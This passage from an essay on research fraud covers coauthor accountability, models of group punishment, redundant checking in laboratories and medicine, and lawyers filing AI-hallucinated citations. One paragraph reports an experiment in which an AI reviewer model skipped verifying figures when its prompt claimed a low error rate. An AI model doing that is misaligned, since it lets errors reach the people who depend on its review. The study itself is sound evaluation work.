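This account is fair to the statistician, who had no reason to be suspicious. It is less clear about a coauthor who could have noticed something but never looked. Some of Stapel's coauthors published tables with visible repetitions. If they did not see the repetitions, they neither knew nor suspected anything, and none of the three conditions applies. Helgesson and Eriksson mention recklessness and a duty to be attentive, but they don't explain how inattentive a coauthor must be to deserve blame.

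One answer is to write down in advance the duties of each role, the events that call for action and what that action should be. If the study plan tells the data manager to compare the readings with the list of samples received, a data manager who skips the comparison has failed at an assigned task, and nobody has to prove that they suspected fraud.

### Should everyone be punished to encourage checking?

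A harsher way to make coauthors check each other's work is to punish all of them when one fabricates results. Supporters argue that responsibility in large teams is so diffuse that nobody feels it, and that researchers would choose their collaborators more carefully if they had more to lose. Many people would be at risk of punishment. Helgesson and Eriksson cite a count in *The Scientist* of more than 320 coauthors on the problematic papers of the eight researchers with the most retractions.

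Helgesson and Eriksson object first that the policy creates new wrongs by treating innocent people as if they had committed misconduct. They add that researchers who consider a system unfair may behave worse, and that punishment harsh enough to have much effect makes new collaborations too risky. They concede that nobody knows how these effects would balance out, and they place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to treat researchers unfairly.

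They see more merit in a milder policy that would hold every co-author responsible only when investigators cannot establish who fabricated the results. Guilty researchers could not then escape responsibility by blaming one another, and honest ones would have a reason to document their work. But some honest authors could not prove their innocence, and the policy conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

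Nobody has established who fabricated the data in the insurance mileage paper, so this policy would have put all five authors at risk. Data Colada could rule out four of them partly because Mazar's emails with Ariely, and the file he sent her, had survived. An equally honest author who routinely deleted old emails might have had no evidence to offer.

### A model of shared punishment

Dömötör, Maniadis and Tsakas offer the most developed argument for holding everyone accountable in *Optimal Culpability in Research Teams* (2024). They model a game between a junior scientist, who may commit fraud, and a senior scientist, who cannot directly see whether the junior has done so. The senior can leave the project, go ahead without checking, or check.

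If she checks, she chooses how carefully. A check gives the right answer with probability 1/2 + *z*, where *z* can be anything up to 1/2, and reduces her payoff by *z*²/2. A check with a very small *z* is hardly better than a coin toss, while one with *z* = 1/2 is always right and reduces her payoff by 0.125. She abandons the project if the check indicates fraud and otherwise continues. Abandoning it gives both scientists a payoff of 0.

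The model also includes an outside authority that catches some fraudulent papers and never accuses an honest author. The junior's penalty is too small to deter him, so if nobody on the team checks, he does better by cheating.

#### Why punishing only those who knew does not help

Suppose that an honest paper is worth 0.4 to the senior and an undetected fraudulent one 0.5, and that the authority catches 40% of frauds. If only the fabricator is held responsible, the senior loses only the value of a fraudulent paper that the authority catches. A fraudulent project is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to her on average. Because this is still positive, she goes ahead without checking, and the junior always cheats.

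Now suppose the authority also punishes a senior who knew. She can avoid this punishment by not checking, and she keeps the 0.3. A check that is 90% accurate (*z* = 0.4) lowers her payoff by 0.08, and if the project is fraudulent she will probably have to abandon it. The project is then worth 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.08 = −0.05 to her. Checking an honest project doesn't benefit her either, because it lowers her payoff by the same 0.08 and gives her a 10% chance of abandoning good work by mistake. So she still does not check, and the junior still always cheats.

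This is the most useful result in the paper. A rule against staying silent about known fraud may be fair, but it gives a selfish coauthor no reason to look for it. The phrase "known risk" in the new American definition of recklessness creates a similar problem if investigators read it narrowly.

#### What changes when the senior also pays

Under group accountability, the authority punishes the senior for a fraudulent paper whatever she knew. Let *a* be her average loss from completing a fraudulent project, *b* her gain from completing an honest one, and *p* the probability that the junior cheats. The value of a check to her is

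(1 − *p*)(1/2 + *z*)*b* − *p*(1/2 − *z*)*a* − *z*²/2.

The first term is her gain from honest projects that pass the check, the second is her loss from frauds that slip through, and the last is the effort of checking. As *z* increases, the first two terms together rise at a rate of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, while the effort rises at a rate of *z*. She therefore does best where the two rates are equal, at *z* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

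If *a* and *b* are both 0.4, the best *z* is also 0.4, so her check is 90% accurate. Going ahead without checking is worth 0.4 − 0.8*p* to her, and checking is worth 0.28 − 0.4*p*. These are equal when *p* is 0.3. If the junior cheats less than 30% of the time, she would rather not check, and if he cheats more than 70% of the time, she would rather walk away.

The junior's temptation, *k*, is the difference between his rewards from a completed fraudulent project and a completed honest one, divided by twice their sum. If the rewards are 7 for fraud and 3 for honesty, after allowing for his own possible punishment, *k* is 0.2. When the senior checks two-thirds of the time, an honest project has about a 93% chance of surviving and a fraudulent one has a 40% chance. Both choices are then worth an average of 2.8 to the junior, so he has no reason to prefer either.

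In the resulting equilibrium, the junior cheats 30% of the time and the senior checks two-thirds of the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Fraud cannot disappear, because if the junior never cheated, the senior would stop checking, and the junior would start cheating again.

Dömötör and colleagues' formulas also show what happens when the senior has more or less to lose. In the table, *b* stays at 0.4 and *k* at 0.2.

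| Senior's loss from fraud (*a*) | How often the junior cheats | How often the senior checks | Accuracy of a check | Fraudulent projects completed, per 100 started | Honest projects completed, per 100 started |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 52% | 81% | 80% | 19 | 40 |
| 0.40 | 30% | 67% | 90% | 12 | 65 |
| 0.49 | 25% | 64% | 92% | 10 | 71 |

Under either of the narrower rules, all 100 projects would be fraudulent. Raising the senior's loss from 0.40 to 0.49 cuts the cheating rate to about 25% and lets more honest work through. She then checks a little less often because each check is more accurate.

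The model always has another equilibrium, in which the senior scientist expects fraud and refuses to collaborate, so no research happens. Dömötör and colleagues set it aside because both scientists prefer the equilibrium with occasional checks. But Helgesson and Eriksson fear the outcome with no research, and the model does not show how a team would avoid it.

Oddly, punishing the junior less can reduce completed fraud in this model. If his penalty becomes lighter and *k* rises from 0.2 to 0.3, he still cheats 30% of the time, but the senior now checks 86% of the time. Completed fraudulent projects fall from 12 in 100 to 7, while completed honest ones fall only from 65 to 64. A planner who wants to maximise honest papers minus fraudulent ones may therefore do best to punish the senior as much as possible and the junior as little as possible. Dömötör and colleagues treat this as a guarantor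 rule and acknowledge that it raises ethical concerns, and few universities would want to punish a fabricator lightly to keep the professor he defrauded alert.

### Do the model's assumptions hold?

Group accountability frightens the senior only if an outsider is likely to catch the fraud. With the earlier figures, the authority catches 40% of frauds. For the senior's average loss to be 0.4, she must lose 1.75 when caught, more than four times what an honest paper is worth to her. If the authority catches only 5%, she must lose 17.5, about the value of 44 honest papers. No university could impose such a penalty on an innocent coauthor and expect people to accept it.

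Whether the junior can be deterred also depends on the chance of detection. In the model, his own penalty deters him if it exceeds (1 − π)/π times the extra reward from undetected fraud, where π is the chance that the authority catches him. The penalty must therefore exceed 1.5 times the extra reward if π is 40%, and 19 times if π is 5%. Dömötör and colleagues argue that junior scientists have little reputation to lose and that the end of a career is the most they face. But that prospect may frighten someone who has spent ten years training for the career. If outsiders caught more frauds, the junior's own penalty might deter him without any need to punish the senior.

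The senior must also be able to make a useful check. With the junior's rewards at 7 and 3, a check must be at least 70% accurate to deter him. Below that, he gains by cheating even if she checks every project, and she can only walk away. The Stanford panel concluded that reasonable care would not have revealed the altered images in Tessier-Lavigne's papers. For frauds of that kind, punishing coauthors would mostly discourage collaboration. Punishing them would make more sense for frauds like Stapel's, which a phone call to a school could have exposed.

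But in Stapel's case the professor cheated and the students relied on him, and the model covers only the reverse. Group accountability would have threatened PhD students who could hardly inspect their supervisor's work, and some might have kept quiet about their doubts to protect their degrees. Dömötör and colleagues acknowledge that teams in which everyone can both cheat and monitor would need a different model. They also save larger teams for later work, although in a team of ten, each member may leave the checking to someone else.

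Finally, the planner in the model counts only papers, so it gives no weight to the harm of punishing an innocent person. In the example with 12 completed frauds, the senior made no check in 10 cases. In the other 2, she made a 90% accurate check that missed the fraud, yet she faces the same penalty as if she had done nothing. Honest juniors are harmed too, because the senior abandons about 5 honest projects in 100 after a false alarm.

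Excusing a senior who had checked would be fairer, but she would have less reason to check carefully because a missed fraud would no longer hurt her. With the same figures and the junior still cheating 30% of the time, her best choice of accuracy would fall from 90% to 69%. The excuse would therefore have to depend on what she checked and how, which brings us back to assigned tasks. Dömötör and colleagues cite a 2009 model by Marx and Squintani in which monitoring can improve a team's results without any group penalty, as long as it is part of someone's job.

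The model shows the weakness of excusing every coauthor who did not know about the fabrication, though it does not justify punishing them all. A coauthor who agreed to compare the data with the printouts but didn't should answer for that failure, while one who made the comparison properly and was deceived should not be blamed.

### Who commits the misconduct?

A rule that makes all authors answer for fabrication would be easier to defend if each were equally likely to be the culprit. Hussinger and Pellens tested whether this is so, using cases in which ORI had found misconduct. Of 232 cases published between 1993 and 2014, 81 involved at least one retracted or corrected paper. After dropping papers with missing or unsuitable records, they had 80 cases and 184 papers, with about five authors each.

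In biomedicine, the first author has usually done most of the experimental work, and the last is the senior author who oversaw it. The authors in between have usually contributed less.

| Position | Share of authors found responsible | Share of other authors |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | 8% |
| Second | 7% | 18% |
| Other middle position | 9% | 55% |
| Last (senior) | 18% | 19% |

Hussinger and Pellens then adjusted for the number of authors, the year and whether someone was the corresponding author. First authors were 37.8 percentage points more likely than middle authors to be responsible. Being the corresponding author added 13.7 points. The estimate for senior authors was 8.0 points, but the true difference could plausibly be zero. In a quarter of the cases, the accused researcher had denied the finding or appealed, and excluding these cases changed the results little.

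These figures are strong evidence that middle authors are unlikely to be the culprits. They are weaker evidence of how often senior scientists cheat, because the sample includes only misconduct that somebody reported and ORI could prove. Investigators may look closely at one person and neglect another, as the Kreipke case showed.

Hussinger and Pellens conclude that the evidence best fits a guarantor rule, under which the leading authors are accountable until an investigation shows who was responsible. The rule would often hold the right person accountable. But it is flawed as a way of preventing fraud if the first author is the guarantor, because the first author is the most likely fabricator and would be vouching for his or her own data. A guarantor who is supposed to check the work should be someone who did not produce it.

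The number of authors held responsible also depends on who is judging. The American data have one responsible author per paper. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific misconduct responsibility attribution*, studied 550 medical papers from cases that China's science ministry published between June 2021 and May 2022. Of the 2,584 authors, 1,462 (57%) were held responsible. Of these, 43% were first authors, 34% were corresponding authors, and the rest, more than 300 people, were in less prominent positions.

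The people whom the Chinese authorities punished may have been guilty themselves. Many of the cases involved buying, selling or ghostwriting papers, and 183 involved violations of authorship rules, such as signing a paper without contributing to it. Several co-authors can each commit such an offence. Penalties also ranged from a warning talk to a ban of five years or more, and Peng and colleagues found that first and corresponding authors were more likely to receive severe ones.

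### Who loses their reputation?

Co-authors can suffer even if no committee punishes them, because other scientists may stop trusting their work. One sign is a fall in citations to unretracted papers they published before the scandal.

Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017), in *The career effects of scandal*, measured this fall among university scientists. According to MIT News, they compared scientists who published papers from 1977 to 2007 that journals later retracted with similar scientists who had no retractions. Citations to the first group's earlier work dropped by 10% on average relative to the second group's. They found a larger penalty for eminent scientists than for less distinguished ones when the cause was fraud or other misconduct, but no such difference after honest mistakes.

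The "Matthew effect" is the tendency for famous members of a team to get most of the credit for its successes. In *The Reverse Matthew Effect*, Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) asked whether famous members also get most of the blame for failures, and seem to have found the opposite. They used the Web of Science, a large citation database, to track citations to coauthors' earlier papers after a retraction. Citations fell little for eminent coauthors but substantially for less eminent ones, especially those who had worked with someone eminent.

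In *Does Science Self-Correct?*, Clancy explains that the team measured an author's eminence in the year before the retraction by number of papers, number of citations or h-index, which combines the two. The retraction had almost no effect on the other work of authors in the top 10%.

The two results may be compatible. Azoulay and colleagues compared more and less distinguished faculty members, and separated fraud from honest mistakes. Jin and colleagues studied who gets blamed within teams, where a less eminent author may be a student. When a famous scientist and an unknown one sign the same retracted paper, readers who don't know what happened may blame the unknown one. When a famous scientist is clearly implicated in fraud, that scientist's reputation may suffer more because readers thought more highly of them beforehand. This explanation is plausible, but neither result proves it.

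Readers who guess this way will often be unfair. First authors are the most common culprits, so suspicion of a junior first author has some basis, but it will also fall on innocent junior colleagues, who often had the least power to demand the raw data. An eminent coauthor could easily have demanded the data but may lose little by not asking. In the model, *a* is then small for the person best placed to check, and when *a* is 0.20, the junior cheats about half the time.

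A journal can reduce guessing about who was responsible by publishing who collected the data, who checked them against the original records, and what an investigation found about each author. If the blood study's retraction notice named the technician and stated that the statistician had received a falsified file, readers would have much less reason to distrust the statistician's other papers.

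## Do several reviewers in a row catch more than one?

In the blood study, the technician's readings go to a data manager, a statistician, a junior doctor and a professor, and then to the journal's referee. The model of shared punishment had only one person who could check, but this chain has five. A falsehood should be much less likely to get past all of them if each checks properly and they don't all miss the same things.

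### The arithmetic

Suppose each reviewer catches a falsehood with probability *d*, whatever the others do. Then all *n* reviewers miss it with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. If each catches half of all falsehoods, one reviewer lets 50% through and three let 12.5% through.

But reviewers may relax because they know others are checking. If three reviewers each catch only 20% of falsehoods, 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% get through, slightly more than one careful reviewer would miss. Each of the three must catch at least 21% for the group to do better than that one reviewer.

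Reviewers can also fail together, for example when they all believe that someone earlier compared the file with the machine's printouts, so nobody does it. If this happens with probability *r*, and each of *n* reviewers otherwise has an independent chance *d* of catching a falsehood, the chance that it gets through is *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)ⁿ. Adding reviewers can't bring that chance below *r*.

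Even reviewers who work hard and assume nothing may find the same falsehoods difficult. Suppose each catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each reviewer still catches 50% overall, but three in a row let 36.5% through, nearly all of them hard ones.

| Assumption | One reviewer misses | Three miss | Ten miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently catches 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
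| Each catches 20% when others are checking | 50% | 51.2% | 10.7% |
| 20% chance that all wrongly assume an earlier check | 60% | 30% | 20.1% |
| Half the falsehoods are easy and half are hard | 50% | 36.5% | 17.4% |

If there is a 20% chance that the reviewers share a false belief, going from three reviewers to ten reduces the miss rate from 30% to about 20%. Keeping the original three but asking who looked at the printouts, and having someone look if nobody did, would reduce the miss rate to 12.5%.

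### Do people relax when someone else is checking?

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested for it with 36 people, nearly all students, who ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their jobs was to verify an automated system's diagnoses by opening the underlying readings, such as temperature and pressure. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was verifying the same diagnoses and that only the team's result would count.

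People working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people with a partner each checked 85. Between them, the two partners in a team checked an average of 125 different diagnoses, which was not significantly more than 112. If partners had worked independently and each checked as many as people working alone, a team would have covered about 137.

This is good evidence that people relaxed, but weaker evidence that a second person adds nothing, because a small experiment can easily miss a real gain of 13 checks. The automation also never failed, so the experiment measured effort, not errors caught. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) did include failures. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even combined, they did no better than one person. But when people expected feedback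 on their own performance, they monitored about as well as those working alone, and the teams found more failures.

Telling people they are accountable may not have the same effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though perhaps careful pilots are more likely to feel that way.

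### When the earlier check came from a machine

People can also become less careful because they trust a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation. Half had a computer aid that alerted them to most events but not to six. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right, but they still missed 2.4 of the six on average, while students without the aid missed 0.2. Overall, though, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events, 89 against 84.

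Skitka then gave the aid to 48 people working alone and 48 pairs. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to mention, and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either figure. Telling participants that they must verify the instructions, or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one, also made no significant difference. Teaching them about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but it didn't help them notice more of the events that the aid left out. The second person also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the results are weaker evidence about colleagues who can give checking their full attention.

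Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a setup closer to a chain of reviewers. They analysed the results of 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the others received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were perfect for the first 240 images, but it missed five defects in the last 80. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

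Both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, took similar amounts of time and said they had tried hard, so none of these measures explained the difference. Cymek and colleagues suspect that students in the robot group looked at the defects without paying full attention to them. If so, a supervisor could not detect the problem by timing reviewers or asking whether they had read everything. But the result is based on only five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

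The students probably missed more because of the robot, but the two together still did much better than a person alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students left its marks in place and found 3.3 of the other five, only about 2% of all defects got through, compared with about 20% for students working alone. Relaxing after a good first check may therefore do little harm. It is much more dangerous when the first check is worse than people think, or when nobody did it.

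### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In a 2021 study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them. The nurses nearly always complied, but only 36 of the checks were independent. In most of the others, one nurse shared information that could influence the second.

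When the rules required a double check, the odds of an error were 11% lower if nurses did it, but the true effect could plausibly have been between 35% lower and 21% higher. When nurses chose to double-check, the odds were 29% lower. They may have checked more thoughtfully when it was their choice, or the nurses who volunteered may have been more careful anyway.

*Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, describes how a check loses its independence. A nurse holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now knows what answer to expect. In an independent check, each nurse works out the dose without knowing the other's result.

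Two randomised trials tested double checks in simulations with planted errors. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses caught more errors than one but still missed many. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a 2026 trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, included 640 opportunities to detect an error. The table compares the results with the detection rate expected if two people caught errors independently, each at the single-check rate.

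| Trial and group | Single check caught | Two independent checks should catch | Double check caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all nurses | 66.3% | 88.6% | 77.7% |
| 2026, under five years' experience | 73.0% | 92.7% | 67.0% |
| 2026, more experienced | 63.2% | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| 2018, wrong dose | 9% | 17% | 33% |
| 2018, wrong vial | 54% | 79% | 100% |

In the 2026 trial, experienced nurses gained nearly as much from a second check as expected if the two checks were independent, but early-career nurses gained nothing. The early-career nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests that they relaxed because someone else would check after them. Some of the shortfall may instead be because certain errors are hard for everyone to catch.

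The pairs in the 2018 trial did better than independence would predict. This may be chance, or two people who talk to each other may notice things that neither would notice alone. Conversation can also suppress a correct suspicion. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* mentions a study in which experienced nurses sometimes talked inexperienced colleagues out of acting on a suspected error. Stapel did much the same to the master's student who noticed suspicious patterns in his data.

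*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that double checks reduce errors. PSQH, a healthcare safety publication, objected that all seven studies that tested for a link had found fewer errors with double checks. On balance, a second check probably helps a little, and the benefit varies widely with who does it and how.

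### People checking AI output

Researchers have done much less work on people who check text or judgements from AI systems. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) still lists as an open question whether reviewers catch an AI system's errors or pass them on.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI-generated ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points but only 29% of those off by two. They rarely revised their own ratings, so even the errors they missed may have done little damage. The figures don't show whether the experts would have been more alert to a human colleague's mistakes.

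AI assistance can also make human reviewers better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, another 2026 study, tested a tool that helps people check whether court filings meet the legal requirements. People who used it were 6% more accurate and over 25% faster. The tool cited passages in the filings, which probably made its suggestions easy to verify.

Outside experiments, the evidence is mostly self-reports. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans, many of whom reported checking AI output, for example against other online sources. A survey can't show how well they checked. One user interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they examined an AI system's work at first but then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others deliberately skipped checks on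 low-priority work, which may be reasonable.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can also be reviewers in the chain, and they can check less when told that earlier work is more accurate than it is. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had one AI model review short financial briefs drafted by another. The reviewing model could look up the correct figures in company filings. Lijo put a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through in 40 reviews. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of all the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. An instruction to treat the claimed rate as unverified hardly helped. This was one model following costs written into its prompt, so it is not evidence about people.

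Using different systems helps more than using the same one repeatedly. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of eleven systems caught 71 and the worst caught 30, but all eleven together caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors. If the systems had missed errors independently, together they would have missed almost none. In all seven cases they missed, Litvak had deleted information that a careful reader should have asked for. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a system that makes hundreds of comments will be right about some of them.

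*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 comparison of reviews of papers from *Nature*-family journals, also found that AI reviewers resemble each other. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. An editor who already has one AI review would therefore probably learn more from a human reviewer than from a second AI.

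### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking takes time that people could spend on something else. A simple test is that a check pays when

chance of fabrication × chance of catching it × loss avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of files contain fabricated data, a check catches half of them, and each one that gets through costs $200,000. A first check is then worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $1,000. A second independent check helps only when the first has missed a fabrication, so it is worth $500, and a third is worth $250. If warning signs raise the chance of fabrication to 10%, the first check is worth $10,000.

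Adding a second reviewer can do more harm than good if both reviewers become less careful. If each catches only 20%, together they catch 36%, and their combined work is worth $720. One careful reviewer's work was worth $1,000, so adding the second loses $280, even before paying for the extra time.

False alarms add to the cost. If a check wrongly flags 10% of honest files, out of 1,000 files it flags about 5 fabricated ones and 99 honest ones. If each false alarm costs $500 to clear up, this adds about $50 to the cost of every check. Because most flagged files are honest, reviewers should respond to a flag by asking about the file rather than accusing anyone.

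*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. The observers in the children's hospital found that double checks took 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Combining these figures gives a rough estimate of 124 hours of checking for each error prevented, though they come from different studies. That much time would be well spent preventing a fatal overdose, but not a harmless delay. ISMP accordingly recommends double checks only for the riskiest medicines and tasks.

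The same reasoning applies to how long a single check should last. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of missing an existing error falls exponentially with time spent. Suppose an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. If 10% do, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft.

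A reviewer who thinks the rate is 1% would spend less than a minute on each draft. This would save about 12 minutes of work but let ten times as many errors through, for an average net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold would lose only about 7 minutes. If Lijo's model is roughly right, a reviewer who is unsure how far to trust a source should lean towards suspicion.

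### Why check near the originator?

A check close to the originator usually takes less work and is more likely to catch fabrication, because the records still exist and the people who made them can answer questions. In the blood study, comparing the data for 10 randomly chosen patients with the machine's printouts had an 81% chance of exposing the technician. If a referee who sees only the manuscript has a 10% chance of noticing anything wrong, it would take 16 such referees, working independently, to do as well. Five years later the printouts may no longer exist, which would make the comparison impossible.

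An early check also protects everyone who uses the result afterwards. If the data manager finds the invented patients, the statistician and the junior doctor don't waste months on them, and no patient receives a different prescription because of them. But an early check can't catch a statistician who later deletes the data of twelve patients because their results are inconvenient, so the work of anyone who changes the data needs its own check.

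Reviewers often check the same thing repeatedly and leave something else unchecked. ISMP gives the example of a cancer patient's body surface area, which determines the dose of chemotherapy. The prescriber calculates it, the electronic health record recalculates it, a nurse practitioner confirms it and several pharmacists check it again. Yet perhaps no one checks that the treatment is for the correct cycle and day. Another calculation of the surface area would add almost nothing, but checking the cycle and day once could prevent a serious error.

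### Where the formula fails

Nobody knows the true rate of fabrication in most fields, and a clean record is weaker evidence of a low rate than it seems. If a laboratory thoroughly checks 300 files and finds no fabrication, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, a check could still be worth $1,000 under the illustrative figures above. A laboratory that has checked only 20 files can't rule out a rate of nearly 14%.

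When a person skips a check, others often bear most of the harm. Suppose a false paper costs the professor $10,000 and costs patients and other researchers $190,000. A check worth $1,000 to all of them together is then worth only $50 to the professor, who may sensibly decide not to spend an afternoon on it. This is a reason for journals, funders or universities to require the check or pay for it. Some harms don't belong in the formula, since few people would accept a preventable death because the checks cost slightly more than the expected compensation.

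The chance of fabrication also depends on how the checking is done. People have less reason to be honest if they know that nobody looks at the printouts, and knowing which ones a colleague will request lets them prepare those in advance. A laboratory that checks a few randomly chosen files each month may therefore prevent more fabrication than it catches, and the formula leaves out that benefit.

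## What happened when AI-written text passed through several professionals?

Lawyers have left unusually good records of what happens when everyone in a chain believes someone else has checked the work. Many now use AI systems for legal research, and these sometimes produce hallucinated citations, which refer to court decisions that do not exist or do not say what the lawyer claims. When a judge finds one, the lawyers often have to explain who wrote the passage, who received it and what each of them assumed.

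A legal citation is also much easier to check than laboratory data. The statistician in the blood study needs the technician's printouts to find out whether a reading came from a patient. A lawyer who receives a citation can look up the decision in a legal database without asking the colleague who supplied it, so every lawyer in the chain can check it.

### Lacey v. State Farm

Jackie Lacey sued the insurer State Farm in a federal court in California, accusing it of wrongly denying or delaying coverage. State Farm withheld some internal notes, claiming they were confidential communications involving lawyers. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as special master, an official who handles part of a case. After a hearing on April 7, 2025, Wilner told both sides to submit short extra briefs about the notes.

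Two firms represented Lacey. Trent Copeland of Ellis George, the most senior lawyer on the team, was preparing for a trial set to start on April 14, the day the brief was due. He did some research with Google's Gemini and two legal AI tools, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, and put the results in an outline. On April 9 he emailed the outline to Ryan Keech and Keian Vahedy at the other firm, K&L Gates, without mentioning AI, and they did not ask whether he had used it.

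Vahedy wrote the first draft. He verified every case he found in his own research but did not check the cases in the outline. He had once worked at Ellis George and believed that Copeland's citations were accurate and already checked. Keech made general comments on the draft and assumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Copeland approved the revisions, and his firm filed the brief. He assumed that the people who drafted it had checked the citations.

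Wilner found the brief persuasive enough to look up some of the decisions. One of them, *Booth v. Allstate*, did not seem to exist. Another was real but did not contain the passage the brief quoted. According to ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*, Wilner eventually concluded that about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way and that at least two of the decisions did not exist.

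Some of the mistakes were only wrong page numbers. The lawyers also argued that the brief had not misstated the law, because real decisions supported the same points. Wilner rightly thought this a weak defence. The technician's thirty readings in the blood study are fabricated even if the drug works. Similarly, a judge who reads a quotation needs to know whether a court wrote it, because its authority comes from the court.

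Wilner emailed the lawyers at about 4 p.m. on April 14 and asked them to check the two citations. Copeland sent his colleagues replacements, which Vahedy confirmed were accurate. About two hours later the team filed a revised brief, and Vahedy told Wilner that the two citations had been included inadvertently. The revised brief still contained about half a dozen AI errors. In the ruling, Wilner attributes the refiling to K&L Gates, but Keech said in a sworn statement that Copeland filed the brief.

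Keech had realised by then that something was wrong with the checking, but he thought the problem was probably limited to the two citations and most likely came from the team's trouble formatting and uploading the document. This explanation was even less convincing than Tessier-Lavigne's theory about PDF software, because formatting errors could not have produced a citation to a court decision that didn't exist.

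The next day Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain themselves and told Copeland or Keech to check every citation personally. Copeland, Keech and Vahedy each did so and reported the remaining errors by April 18. A random check of just five of the 27 citations would probably have alerted them earlier, because Vahedy would have had an 89% chance of picking at least one of the nine bad ones.

### Why the refiling was worse

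Wilner criticised Copeland's undisclosed use of AI and both firms' failure to check the first brief. He thought the refiling was perhaps the most serious fault. Before his email, the K&L Gates lawyers could say they had trusted a respected colleague. Afterwards, they knew at least two citations were bad and had no good explanation, yet they checked only the replacements.

Other lawyers have made similar corrections. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a lawyer learned that quotations in his filing did not exist. He removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the decisions in place. *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (Masnick, 2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

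These lawyers treated the warning as a list of items to fix, but it should also have made them doubt everything else from the same source. When Laskowski learned of the repeated values in one of her spider papers, she doubted the others too and went back to the files behind them.

Judges have begun to tie penalties to what lawyers do after a warning. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, cites a June 2026 ruling in which a federal appeals court instructed lawyers who discover an error to tell the judge and the other side at once and to explain where it came from. The court suspended the lawyers in that case from practising before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI and apologised when they tried to correct their filing.

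Leniency towards honest lawyers is sensible because it encourages them to speak up while a judge can still ignore the false material. But an apology should not cancel the whole penalty, because a lawyer could then skip the check and plan to apologise if anyone noticed. Wilner accepted that Copeland and his colleagues were sincerely sorry and would not do it again, but he still penalised their firms to deter other lawyers.

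### What lawyers certify under Rule 11

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who present a document to a federal court certify that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, existing law supports their legal arguments. They must have formed that belief "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances."

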